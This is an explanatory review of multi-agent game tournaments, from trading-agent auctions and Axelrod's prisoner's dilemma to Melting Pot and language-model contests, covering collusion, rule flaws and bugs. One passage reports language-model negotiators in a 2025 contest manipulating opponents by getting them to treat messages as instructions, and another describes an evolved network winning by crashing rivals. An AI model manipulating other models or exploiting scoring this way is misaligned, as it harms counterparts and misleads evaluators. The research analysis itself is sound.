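To discourage agents from holding back until the end, the organisers allowed a hotel auction to close after roughly a minute without a new bid. Stone and colleagues report that if ATTac-2000 was not already in line to win enough rooms of a given type, it bid $1 above the asking price for a few more. It tried for eight rooms when the price was zero, at least four when the price was $10 or less, at least two up to $20 and at least one up to $50. This secured some cheap rooms if the auction closed early and kept the agent's options open if it did not. The team accepted that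 it might waste $40 to $50 on each type of room.

The hotel auctions usually stayed open until the end of the game. In *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*, Stone, Schapire and colleagues (2011) recall that most teams found it best to delay all serious bidding until then. The auctions were supposed to let bidders watch prices rise and respond, but this waiting made them work more like sealed-bid auctions, in which nobody sees the other offers until it is too late to react. Agents therefore had little warning when several of them bid around $1,000 for the same rooms and the price shot up.

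The ATTac-2000 team later tested how many high bids it took to cause a spike. They ran their agent against seven modified versions of itself. Some were *high-bidders*, which planned around current prices and then offered whatever a room was worth to the whole trip, often more than $1,000. The others were *low-bidders*, which offered only $50 above the asking price.

| High-bidders among the seven rivals | Games | ATTac-2000's average lead over each high-bidder | Average lead over each low-bidder |
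|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 9,526 | none in the game |
| 6 | 87 | 10,679 | 1,389 |
| 5 | 84 | 10,310 | 2,650 |
| 4 | 48 | 10,005 | 4,015 |
| 3 | 21 | 5,067 | 3,639 |
| 2 | 282 | 209 (not significant) | 2,710 |

Subtracting one lead from the other shows which kind of bidding scored better. With two high-bidders in the game, each beat the low-bidders by about 2,500 points. With three, the high-bidders trailed by about 1,400 points, and with four by about 6,000. High bidding was clearly good for two agents but bad once a third adopted it, because each type of room had 16 units. Two high-bidders could push up the price only if they wanted all 16 between them, which would mean putting all their clients in the same hotel on the same night.

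ATTac-2000 avoided the worst of this by predicting high prices for popular rooms. It also used information from outside the simulator. The competition's website listed each game's participants in advance, so the agent downloaded the list, compared it with a database of teams that had bid high before, and switched on its price forecasts only when at least three of those teams were playing. Some people at the event questioned whether this was ethical. The organisers had unintentionally made it possible by publishing the bidders' names while hiding individual bids during play.

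For 2001 the organisers changed three things. Flight prices now tended to rise, at rates that varied by flight and were hidden from agents. One randomly chosen hotel auction closed each minute from the fourth to the eleventh minute of a 12-minute game, so agents could no longer leave all their hotel bids to the end. The organisers also handed out entertainment tickets unevenly. Stone and colleagues describe the changes as minor on the surface, but say they made the game much richer strategically. The changes removed the reason for the unwanted behaviour, which the storage charges in the supply-chain game did not do.

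### livingagents, the winner of 2001

The 2001 competition drew 19 agents from nine countries. A company called Living Systems entered livingagents, which took almost the opposite approach to the previous year's last-minute bidders. At the start of the game it chose its trips and bid for everything they required, and it never revised that plan. It offered $1,001 for each hotel room.

An agent that bid $1,001 was almost sure to get its rooms, but it paid only the sixteenth-highest bid, which depended on the other agents. Committing early also let livingagents buy flights before they became more expensive and avoid buying rooms or tickets it could not use. But the plan made sense only if hotel prices ended up near the levels livingagents expected, which required the other agents to respond to prices and keep them stable.

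In the final, livingagents averaged 3,670 points over 24 games and ATTac-2001, a redesigned entry from the previous year's winning team, averaged 3,622. ATTac-2001 kept retraining its price forecasts between games. It trailed livingagents by more than 250 points per game after 16 games, but by only 22 points per game before the last one. It needed to beat livingagents by 514 points in that game to finish first, but scored 647 points fewer.

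The difference may have been due to luck. Organisers at the University of Michigan used earlier games to estimate how much an agent's score depended on the clients it received. After adjusting for this, ATTac-2001 led by 4,154 to 4,094. ATTac-2001's own team reported this adjustment, which favours its agent, but the two approaches scored almost the same with or without it.

Stone and colleagues then built EarlyBidder, an agent that copied the livingagents approach. They tested it in two fields, one made up almost entirely of copies of their own agent and the other almost entirely of EarlyBidders.

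| Field of eight agents | Games | Average score of EarlyBidder | Average score of ATTac-2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EarlyBidder, seven versions of ATTac-2001 | 197 | 2,869 | 2,494 to 2,614 |
| Seven EarlyBidders, one ATTac-2001 | 27 | −4,880 | 2,431 |

A single EarlyBidder beat every version of ATTac-2001, but when seven played together, each lost almost 5,000 points a game. Their clients' trips were worth 9,870 points on average, compared with 8,909 for ATTac-2001's clients. But the scores imply that each EarlyBidder spent about 14,750 on flights, rooms and tickets, while ATTac-2001 spent about 6,500. ATTac-2001 mostly avoided the expensive hotels and accepted slightly worse trips.

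Hotel prices were very sensitive to extra demand. The ATTac team estimated from several hundred games in an earlier round that each room an agent tried to buy beyond its fair share of two raised the price of all its rooms by about 35%. If two rooms cost $100 each, four would cost $729 in total (4 × $100 × 1.35²). When at least sixteen bids of $1,001 arrive for the same type of room, each room costs $1,001, and a two-night stay costs more than any client's trip could be worth.

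Stone and colleagues call the livingagents strategy a parasite and compare it with Kaplan's program, the Santa Fe winner. Kaplan's program waited to bid until the other traders had found the price, while livingagents bid before they had found it. Both strategies relied on other traders to find the price, and stopped working when none did.

EarlyBidder may have behaved differently from the real livingagents, because it was built from ATTac-2001's code with a simpler way of forecasting prices. The seven ATTac agents in the first field could not learn from the games they were playing, and Stone and colleagues suspect that retraining might have kept EarlyBidder from beating them. A separate experiment with eight different agents gives this some support. EarlyBidder ranked first while the others were learning mainly from old tournament games, but third once they had trained only on games from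 the experiment.

None of this caused trouble in the final, where livingagents was one of eight agents and most of the others were responding to prices. If several teams had used the same strategy, the tournament would probably have shown the collapse directly, as the supply-chain contest did two years later. The competition produced an unexpected strategy, but the researchers had to copy it themselves to find out what was wrong with it.

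The organisers do not appear to have changed the hotel auction in response. In 2002 the sixteen highest bidders still got the rooms, each at the price of the lowest winning bid. A Living Systems entry with the same name reached the final again and came sixth of eight.

### A field that learned from the same past games

To plan trips in the 2002 Trading Agent Competition, agents had to predict hotel prices before any hotel auction had closed. *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey, conducted after the event, that asked all 19 teams how their agents made these predictions. Sixteen replied, and thirteen of those had agents that used explicit forecasts in the tournament. About ten of the thirteen simply averaged prices from earlier games, and most of these teams chose the games in advance and did not update the set during the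 final.

Such a forecast assumes that rivals will keep behaving as they did in earlier rounds. SouthamptonTAC, which came second, was more careful. Its designers sorted past games into competitive, semi-competitive and non-competitive, with typical prices for each. The agent used recent games to decide which category the current game belonged to, and switched categories for the last eight games of the final.

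Only three agents took the current game's flight prices into account, although this was one of the main things that separated good forecasts from poor ones. Walverine, the Michigan team's own entry, did so without using past games. It calculated the prices at which supply would equal demand if every agent took prices as given, and its forecasts were as accurate as those of the agents that had learned from the records. This method relies on rivals being roughly sensible, but not on their repeating past behaviour.

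Wellman and colleagues also suggest that simplicity was probably important to livingagents' success in 2001. An agent that makes all its decisions at the start has fewer chances to go wrong, as some of the more complicated entries did.

### Faults in single agents

SouthamptonTAC crashed in one game of the 2001 final after buying many flights but no hotel rooms, and lost more than 3,000 points. That game lowered its average score from 3,531 to 3,253 and kept it from finishing third.

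ATTac-2001's designers entered it again in 2002 with the forecasting models it had learned in 2001, and it finished first in a qualifying stage of 440 games. For the semifinals they retrained it on the 2002 games and moved it to different computers, and it failed to reach the final. Their possible explanations include a software bug, bad luck over only 14 games, unrepresentative training data and improved rivals.

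A Michigan study of the 2002 forecasts suggested that year's version of ATTac had a bug. The 2001 models would have predicted prices in the semifinals and finals better than any other agent did, and another agent had made good forecasts after learning from the 2002 games. In 2003 the team entered ATTac-2001 again with its original models, and the agent won. The 2002 tournament had shown that something was wrong with that year's version, but finding the cause took separate analysis.

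Some weaknesses did not show up in the competition results. ATTac-2001 handled uncertainty about hotel prices by drawing many possible prices from its forecast and averaging the bids that each one would justify. Stone and colleagues considered this a central part of their design, but in later experiments a version that used only the average forecast did better. In the longest experiment, of 622 games, the simpler version scored 166 points above the average of all the agents, while the tournament version scored 122 above. Bidding from the average also worked better in similar tests of two other entries, RoxyBot and Walverine.

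At least two of the three teams had therefore entered a weaker version of their agent in a competition. ATTac-2001 still came second in 2001, and that result gave its designers no reason to suspect this part of the program. The entries differed in so many ways that the final scores could not show which features had helped. Running two versions of the same agent side by side did show this, and a team can do that without outside entrants.

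### Negotiation contests

Negotiating agents deal with each other directly, whereas agents in the trading games could affect one another only through bids and purchases. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has leagues for negotiation between agents and leagues for negotiation between agents and people. Its 2025 supply-chain league had 20 qualified teams.

In *Relative Performance of Bilateral Multiattribute Negotiation Strategies in Open Markets*, Brue, Shymanski and colleagues study another of the competition's leagues, where pairs of agents bargain repeatedly over several issues at once. They note that researchers have studied this kind of bargaining in tournaments with a small, fixed number of agents, whereas they are interested in large open marketplaces with many copies of well-known types. The Santa Fe and travel-game experiments suggest that this difference matters, because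 a strategy that does well as one entry among many may do badly when it is common. The competition publishes its entries' code, so outsiders can test for this without first rebuilding the winner, which the ATTac team had to do with livingagents.

In 2025, researchers at MIT ran a large negotiation contest among language-model agents, and some of the entries tried to manipulate the opposing model instead of simply bargaining with it. Agents in the travel game could send the auction server only a price and a quantity, so they had no way to tell a rival what to do. A language model reads its opponent's messages and may treat part of them as instructions. An entrant can therefore win by exploiting how the other model handles text, even if its offers are poor.

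This makes a contest's results harder to interpret. A high average score could mean that an agent is good at reaching agreements, or at getting other models to ignore their own side's interests. To separate the two, researchers would need to read the conversations or replay the same negotiations with an opponent that resists manipulation.

### Which kind of failure was each one?

Southampton's crash was an agent defect, and ATTac's failure in 2002 probably was too. A language model that obeys its opponent in a negotiation also has a defect, although the failure appears only when the opponent tries to cause it. If the organisers did not want contestants to win this way, the scoring is also flawed, because it rewards manipulation as well as good bargaining.

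The last-minute bidding of 2000 came from a flaw in the rules. The organisers could remove it by changing how flight prices moved and how hotel auctions closed, without asking anyone to write a different kind of agent.

The efficiency loss in the Santa Fe simulations was an interaction failure. Changing the rules might have reduced it, but the same rules worked well with a more varied set of traders, and even with traders that made random offers.

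The livingagents case is harder to classify. Seven EarlyBidders lose money because of what they do together, which makes it an interaction failure. But the hotel auction also encouraged very high bids, because winners paid the sixteenth-highest bid rather than their own. If each winner had paid what it bid, a $1,001 bid would have been expensive even for a lone agent. Nobody seems to have tested whether that change would have stopped the strategy or led entrants to another one.

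## What have game tournaments exposed, including collusion and rule-breaking?

The Santa Fe winner and livingagents each did well because the mix of opponents happened to suit them. The same is true of the program that won the best-known computer tournaments, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The programs played the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows:

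| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But two players who both defect score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by cooperating. Over many rounds, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, so cooperating can be the better choice.

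Axelrod invited academics and readers of computer hobbyist magazines to send in programs. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and its average payoff decided its rank. In the first tournament every match had the same fixed length, so an entrant could plan to defect at the end, when the opponent had no time to retaliate. Axelrod kept the match lengths secret in the second tournament.

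Tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first of 200 rounds and draws the rest, finishing with 199 points to 204. It wins tournaments because two cooperative programs earn 600 points each over 200 rounds, while two that always defect earn 200 each.

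Tit for tat's success depends on having enough cooperative opponents. Suppose three copies of tit for tat and one constant defector play each other. Each tit for tat scores 600 + 600 + 199 = 1,399, and the defector scores 3 × 204 = 612. With three defectors and one tit for tat, each defector scores 204 + 200 + 200 = 604, and tit for tat comes last with 597.

Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation once the opponent does, it does not try to outscore the opponent, and its behavior is easy for other programs to recognize. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that success came from the program itself and how much from the other entries. They recovered the original Fortran code of all 63 second-round entries and reran the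 tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the time. Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit for tat but tries to break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random numbers could have produced a different winner.

The second-round entrants knew how the first round had gone. Many of their programs would have beaten tit for tat against the first round's field, according to the survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*, but the second round had a different set of programs. Knight and colleagues point out that many of the new programs either resembled tit for tat or aimed to cooperate with programs like it. The entries cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, which was close to ideal for tit for tat.

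When the 63 originals competed in a field of 272 strategies, the best of them, Borufsen's entry, came only sixteenth. Most of the top strategies came from computer search rather than human design, and these seem to have done well partly by exploiting weak opponents. Small changes to the field mattered much less. With up to four newer strategies added to the original 63, tit for tat still won in 61% to 85% of cases.

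Tit for tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two can keep retaliating against each other. In reruns where 1% of moves came out wrong, Borufsen's entry moved ahead of tit for tat, though it ranked only tenth. Knight and colleagues call this test not entirely fair, since the entrants would probably have planned for errors if the rules had included them. But the reruns also show that the original tournaments could not expose a weakness that their rules never triggered.

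The reruns also exposed a bug in Danny Champion's entry, which had come second in the original event. Its code counted the opponent's cooperative moves but did not reset the count between matches, so moves from one match could be counted in the next. With the bug fixed, the entry came twelfth. Nobody can tell whether the bug affected the original result, because the program that ran the matches has not survived.

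### How Southampton won the 2004 tournament

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao ran new tournaments in 2004 and 2005. Unlike the organizers of earlier contests, they allowed researchers to enter more than one program each. A team from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs that worked together, and took the top three places in 2004.

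The programs could not communicate directly, so they signalled through their moves. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe the method, which they developed for their Southampton entries, in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Every program on the team begins each match with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever the opponent does, and checks the opponent's opening against the sequences it knows. If it recognises the team's chosen leader, it cooperates for the rest of the match while the leader defects. If it recognises another ordinary team member, both cooperate. It defects against anyone else for the rest of the match. The leader plays a sound ordinary strategy, such as tit for tat, against outsiders.

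Suppose a match lasts 200 rounds and, for simplicity, the leader and its helpers share one opening sequence: cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, defect. The opening in the 2004 contest took five to ten moves, according to *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018). During the opening, the leader and a helper both cooperate twice and both defect three times, so each scores 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9. Over the other 195 rounds, the leader gets 5 points a round and the helper gets nothing.

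| Match over 200 rounds | First program's score | Second program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leader against helper | 9 + 195 × 5 = 984 | 9 + 195 × 0 = 9 |
| Tit for tat against helper | 9 + 195 × 1 = 204 | 14 + 195 × 1 = 209 |
| Two cooperative programs | 200 × 3 = 600 | 200 × 3 = 600 |

Together, the leader and the helper earn 993 points, fewer than the 1,200 that two cooperative programs would earn. The team gives up points overall to concentrate them on one entry. The helper also hurts outsiders, who score about 204 points against it instead of the 600 they would score against a cooperative opponent. Each helper therefore puts the leader 780 points ahead of a tit-for-tat outsider, and ten helpers put it 7,800 ahead.

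Slany and Kienreich, who were rival entrants, report the 2004 scores in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Southampton's best three entries scored 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511, and the best program from outside any group scored 100,611. By the arithmetic above, about 21 perfect helpers would produce the winner's 16,446-point lead over that program. Slany and Kienreich count 112 Southampton entries among 223, while *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) gives 60 among 233. Both counts are far above 21, so the scheme probably gained much less than it could have. Slany and Kienreich also doubted that all 112 had worked as a single group.

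The collusion also changed the ranking of the honest programs, making it a misleading guide to good strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. The best of them was GRIM, a standard strategy the organisers had included, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Slany and Kienreich's own OmegaTitForTat finished seven points behind. It occasionally offers to cooperate again, which breaks cycles of retaliation with an ordinary opponent but loses points to a helper that never responds. Slany and Kienreich argue that GRIM did well because half the field defected against outsiders. GRIM had also played slightly more games, and by their estimate OmegaTitForTat would have finished ahead if both had played the same number.

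### Why the rules rewarded it

The Southampton scheme was collusion, because it took points from everyone outside the group. Some critics thought it broke the spirit of the game, because the two prisoners in the original story cannot communicate. But it broke no rule, since the organisers had asked for multiple entries, and Slany and Kienreich report that the call for participation explicitly allowed strategies that cooperated with each other.

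The flaw came from awarding the title to the single program with the highest total while letting each team decide how many programs to send. A team could therefore raise one entry's score by adding others whose own scores did not matter. Slany and Kienreich took this further than Southampton, submitting a leader with more than 10,000 numbered clones, of which the organisers admitted one. They estimated that 100 more helpers would have added 100,000 points to their best entry and only 20,000 to each outsider, enough to put their entry first. When two groups compete, the larger can win even if it plays worse against everybody else.

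Limiting each team to one entry stops a team from openly entering several cooperating programs, but the organisers then have to know who belongs to which team. Slany and Kienreich tested this in 2004 by inventing a student from Timisoara in Romania, "Constantin Ionescu". They wrote his email with deliberate typing errors and sent it from a free Romanian account. His programs cooperated with their other entries, and as far as they could tell, the organisers never noticed. They had prepared more fake identities. Slany also taught 750 computer science students a year, and a teacher could in theory recruit real people to submit cooperating programs.

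In 2005 the organisers ran a separate league with one program per team. Slany and Kienreich came a close second and suspected the winner, APavlov, of colluding, because some of the lowest-scoring programs had kept cooperating with it while it defected. They then found that the same programs had done this with OmegaTitForTat, their own program, which was not designed to collude. Both strategies occasionally offer cooperation to repair a breakdown, and those offers seem to have triggered the weak programs' cooperation by chance. Slany and Kienreich concluded that APavlov had most likely not colluded.

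They also proved that no general method can always determine from two programs' code whether they collude. In outline, someone could write a program that first runs an arbitrary calculation and colludes only if the calculation finishes. A perfect collusion detector could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing showed no general method can do. The proof matters less in practice because real matches have a limited number of rounds, so organisers can play the two programs together and see whether one gives points to the other, though not whether its author intended this.

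Another remedy is to let successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones die out, as in the later Santa Fe simulations. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the leader-and-helper scheme ineffective under such conditions because the leader depends on helpers that score badly and disappear. Rogers and colleagues, however, claim that their approach holds up in this format when the game has errors. The two claims can both be true, because team members who cooperate with each other and defect against outsiders don't have to sacrifice themselves, and they avoid the retaliation that errors set off between tit-for-tat players.

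Errors made it harder for the team to recognise its own members, since one wrong move could spoil the opening. Rogers and colleagues solved this with error-correcting codes from telecommunications, which a receiver can still read after some of the signal has changed. They found that a team usually needed to make up less than 15% of the field to improve its leader's chances. In both years, a Southampton entry won the version of the contest with errors.

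Group strategies were known before the 2004 event. Slany had entered one in a contest in 1988, and the French researchers Delahaye and Mathieu had published experiments with "master" and "slave" programs. The organisers could have simulated the effect in a few minutes before the event. The event showed how readily entrants would exploit an invitation to send several programs. At least two teams independently prepared large groups, and one of them also forged an identity.

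### Programs that read each other's code

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have held tournaments in which a program can inspect its opponent directly, which is a less crude way to recognise an ally than a shared opening. In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a prisoner's dilemma tournament there in which each program received the other's source code before choosing. Each pair of programs met only once, so neither could punish the other later. A program that returned no valid answer within ten seconds counted as having failed to choose.

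Reading an opponent's code lets a program cooperate only with opponents that will cooperate in return, but it creates new ways to fail. If program A decides by running program B, and B decides by running A, each keeps starting the other and neither reaches an answer. Each works against a simpler opponent, so the failure appears only when two such programs meet. A programmer can avoid the loop by writing a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but that program won't cooperate with a cooperative program that another team wrote differently, much as the separately trained Hanabi players failed to understand each other's hints.

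A second LessWrong contest, the Darwin Game of 2020, let entrants use their opponents' code in a repeated game of dividing points. Several entrants, who called themselves the Clone Army, agreed in the forum's comments to build their programs around shared code and to cooperate with any program that contained it. Each member entered one program, so a limit on entries per person would not have stopped them. They made the plan in public, which the Southampton team had not needed to do.

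### A win outside the game

Entrants in all these contests won or lost by choosing legal moves, but some games in a 1997 student contest at the University of Texas at Austin ended in a different way. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe the contest in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of cases in which evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection, found solutions their designers had not expected.

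Students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board of unlimited size. Most used ordinary search methods, but one entry was a neural network trained with an evolutionary algorithm. Because of how it encoded moves, the network could specify extremely distant squares, and the algorithm found that playing one at the start won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

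The crashes exposed a defect in the opponents, since a program can store only the occupied squares of an unlimited board and use very little memory. They also exposed a flaw in the rules, because the organisers counted a crash as a loss and did not limit how distant a move could be. Nobody on the winning side had to think of the attack or intend it, because the algorithm kept whatever won and had no information about whether a win came from good play or a crash.

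An author who played only against copies of the same program might never have found the trick, because it works only on opponents that store the whole board. Playing a few different opponents was enough to expose it. A designer could also have found the defect without a tournament, by testing the program with extreme but legal moves.

### Crashes and blocked maps in 2019

The 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest, a block-delivery game, had only four entries, but three of its participants or organisers published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Each team controlled ten agents on a grid, and each agent could see only five squares in each direction. Every pair of teams played three simulations of 500 steps. Liverpool won with 22 of a possible 27 points.

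The team from the Technical University of Denmark came third, and its agents broke down in all three simulations against a team from Brno. Jensen and Villadsen (2020), in *GOAL-DTU*, attribute the failures to timing. The server waits up to four seconds for the agents to choose their actions, but moves on early if all of them have answered. In the team's own tests there were always some agents that did nothing, so every step took the full four seconds. Steps were much faster in the contest, and the agents' software seems to have lost synchronisation with the server. The team had never seen this happen, so it had not written the agents to recover from a restart.

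After the contest, the team found that allowing two seconds per step prevented the failure. Its tests had missed the defect because they were unintentionally slow, and one rehearsal with all the agents responding would probably have revealed it. The contest exposed the defect by creating ordinary conditions that those tests had left out, and no opponent had to be clever or hostile.

The Danish agents also clogged the map. Each one collected up to four blocks, one on each side, before the team chose a task. This guaranteed a supply of blocks but made the agents too wide for narrow passages, and the contest added new obstacles during the game. About halfway through each simulation against the Canadian team, around half of the Danish agents could no longer move. The Danish team had no working way to detect this and had not programmed the action that clears obstacles.

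The clutter also hindered opponents. Ahlbrecht and colleagues examined Liverpool's only defeat, 130 points to 40 against the Danish team. Liverpool's agents normally completed their first task around step 200. In this game, the Danish agents and their blocks crowded the area around the goal zone where one Liverpool agent was waiting for deliveries. At step 191 the other Liverpool agents were destroying the blocks they had collected, and the team did not score until step 351. Liverpool's scoreless simulation had shown the same weakness, but here the Danish team exposed it by accident, through a habit that mostly hurt its own play.

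In the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest, the Canadian team, from Carleton University, tried to obstruct its rivals by assigning some agents to guard the goal zones and disable opponents there. Vezina and Esfandiari (2020) reviewed the replays in *The Requirement Gatherers' Approach to the 2019 Multi-Agent Programming Contest Scenario*. In six of nine simulations the guards stopped at most one delivery, and in the best they stopped five. Several guards sometimes watched the same empty zone. Vezina and Esfandiari call the guards' performance extremely poor and think a team made up entirely of builders would have done better.

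The organisers, Ahlbrecht and colleagues, attribute Liverpool's scoreless simulation against the Canadian team to the guards, but Vezina and Esfandiari record no stopped deliveries in it. They counted only attacks on an agent that stood in a goal zone with a block attached, so they may have left out attacks on the Liverpool agent that waited there for the others. Even with a complete replay, the measured size of a failure can depend heavily on how researchers define it.

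The Canadian team's most damaging fault was an error in its own planning program, which left agents waiting for each other whenever a task needed more than two blocks. The team found and fixed the error midway through the first simulation of its last match. It had scored 200 points in its first seven simulations, and scored 390 in the next two. The opponents differed, so the fix may not explain the whole gain, but the team's only win came straight after it. One student had spent 500 to 600 hours on the entry, yet the fault was still there on the day of the contest, although any internal test with a three-block task should have triggered it.

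Faults of this kind have been common throughout the contest's history. In its early years, according to Ahlbrecht and colleagues, the contest mainly helped participants debug their systems, and teams also found bugs in the programming platforms they had built on. Entrants kept avoiding the teamwork that the organisers hoped to study. After the cow-herding game, the organisers designed a city scenario in which agents could assemble products together, but after its first run in 2016 they had to make joint assembly compulsory.

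### Tournaments with language models

In recent events, language models either play the games or write the programs that play them. The events differ in who supplies the agents, which affects what each event can expose.

In the MindGames challenge, part of the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, entrants submitted language-model agents to play text-based games. These included Codenames, where partners give each other one-word clues, Secret Mafia, where some players hide their role from the rest, and a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where two agents could form a pact against the third. The organisers ranked the agents by their results. As with the 2025 negotiation contest, somebody has to read the transcripts to learn whether a losing agent reasoned badly, believed a lie or sent a move in a form the game could not read.

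CodeClash, by contrast, compared models that its organisers had chosen. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write and improve programs that compete in six games, including poker, a snake game and a contest between simulated robots. Between rounds, each model could study the results and change its code. They report that, across 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each, the models struggled to work out from the results why they had lost and often changed their programs without checking that the changes helped. The models' files also grew disorganised and repetitive as the rounds went on.

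The researchers also matched leading models with a program by an expert human programmer, and the models lost every round. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tournament among eight models, all working from similar instructions, had produced winners in that game without showing how far they were from good play, which the expert's program revealed at once. Researchers have similarly exposed weaknesses in strong poker and Go programs by building opponents specifically to beat them.

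A fixed list of models lets organisers repeat every match, give every model the same instructions and change one thing at a time. Knight and colleagues could do this with Axelrod's entries only after decades and a good deal of repair work. But no one in CodeClash could enter 100 helpers, invent a student or agree on shared code with another team. The models could still have found tricks inside the games, as the tic-tac-toe network did, but they had no control over who took part.

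## How do competition entries behave with partners they have never met?

In most of the contests described so far, an agent's opponents were programs that other teams had built to win. An agent in everyday use will also meet agents that are generous, stubborn or idle. Some recent competitions test how entries handle such partners by placing each one among background agents that the organisers built and kept hidden.

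*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a widely used version of this method, explains why the partners must be unfamiliar. Agents that train together can adapt so closely to each other's habits that they fail with anyone else, as the Hanabi agents did.

### How the test works

The organisers first publish the game's map, objects and rules, together called the *substrate*. Entrants can train in it as much as they like, so only the other agents are new in the final test.

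The organisers then build the partners. In Melting Pot, they use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and choose the rewards to produce a particular behaviour, such as cleaning up only when others do. They run 10 to 30 trial games with each candidate partner and discard any that does not behave as intended.

A *scenario* is a substrate combined with a group of supplied agents. The organisers publish some scenarios for practice and hold others back. In each game they mix copies of an entry with supplied agents. If the copies are in the majority, they are *residents* and the supplied agents are *visitors*, and the game tests whether the copies keep cooperating when newcomers are present. If the copies are in the minority, they have to fit in with other agents' customs.

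In the game Clean Up, seven players pick apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Suppose five copies of an entry play with two supplied free-riders, which pick apples but never clean. The copies collect 10, 10, 8, 6 and 6 apples, and the free-riders collect 20 each. The entry's return is the average for its copies, 40 / 5 = 8. The group's return is the total for all seven players, 40 + 40 = 80. To make different games comparable, the organisers rescale an entry's return so that the worst baseline gets 0 and the best gets 1. If those baselines earned 2 and 6, this entry would score (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5.

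### The Melting Pot Contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 event. Entrants had to supply agents for four games: Clean Up, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma arena, a game in which sixteen players plant berries of competing colours, and one in which nine players claim territory and can eliminate each other. The supplied agents included free-riders, unconditional cooperators, aggressors, agents that did nothing, and "grim" players that cooperated until an opponent had defected a set number of times.

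Teams practised on 22 public scenarios, whose code they could read. The organisers held back 51 others of the same general kinds. For ten days, teams could submit agents to 12 of these and see only their scores. Each team then chose up to three of its submissions for the final test, in which the organisers normally ran 80 games per scenario. The practice stage drew 73 teams, and 23 stayed to the end. Eight of the 23 beat the best baseline on the hidden scenarios. The baselines included random agents and several published learning methods.

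The winning team used no machine learning. It wrote separate rules for each game and refined them by watching how they did in the practice scenarios. In the territory game, each copy of its agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots at the walls. If a neighbour did not do the same, the copy treated it as an outsider and later tried to attack it. Southampton's prisoner's dilemma programs had used their opening moves in the same way. Another highly ranked team also programmed its agents to recognise each other and attack the rest. In one game that Trivedi and colleagues describe, two copies of an entry killed the only supplied agent and then shared its territory.

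The organisers included free-riders in Clean Up to see whether entries could resist them, but some entries took advantage of the supplied agents instead. The winning team's agents lined up along a wall to identify each other, and then the two nearest the water began cleaning. Those two left to pick apples once they saw two or three other players in the river. In scenarios where the supplied agents would clean if somebody else started, an entry could start cleaning and leave the supplied agents to finish. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial, since the river got cleaned.

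Among the top twelve submissions, those that earned high returns often left the supplied agents with low returns, and the problem was worst among hand-written programs. Testing a program only with copies of itself could not have revealed this, because every player would pass the recognition check and the rule for attacking outsiders would never apply. But the teams wrote these rules deliberately, so attacking strangers was a defect only by the organisers' standards.

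The scoring rewarded teams whose agents exploited the difference between insiders and outsiders. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote the welfare of the group, but they ranked teams only on their own agents' returns. They had assumed that learning agents would not exploit this difference, and had not considered hand-written agents. In hindsight, they thought they should have used several measures of group welfare.

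One team found that self-play during training gave its agents bad habits in two of the games because they had no competitors. The agents improved when the team added others that only gathered food. The team also planned for its agents to recognise each other in the berry game by turning blue, an unpopular colour, but had mixed up blue and red in its display. The team noticed the mistake on the last day and did poorly in that game.

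### Did the best entries cooperate better?

The top two teams won by doing very well in a few games and badly in the others. An average can hide the bad results. Suppose one entry scores 3.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 in the four games and another scores 1.0 in each. The first has the higher average, 1.1 to 1.0, although it did worse in three of the four games. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams within each game.

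The ranking stayed the same when it was recalculated using the *inter-quartile mean*, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of each team's runs and averages the rest, though the gaps between teams shrank. For four runs scoring 1, 2, 3 and 10, the inter-quartile mean is 2.5, while the ordinary average is 4. This check guards against a few unusual runs deciding the order, but not against a score that measures the wrong thing.

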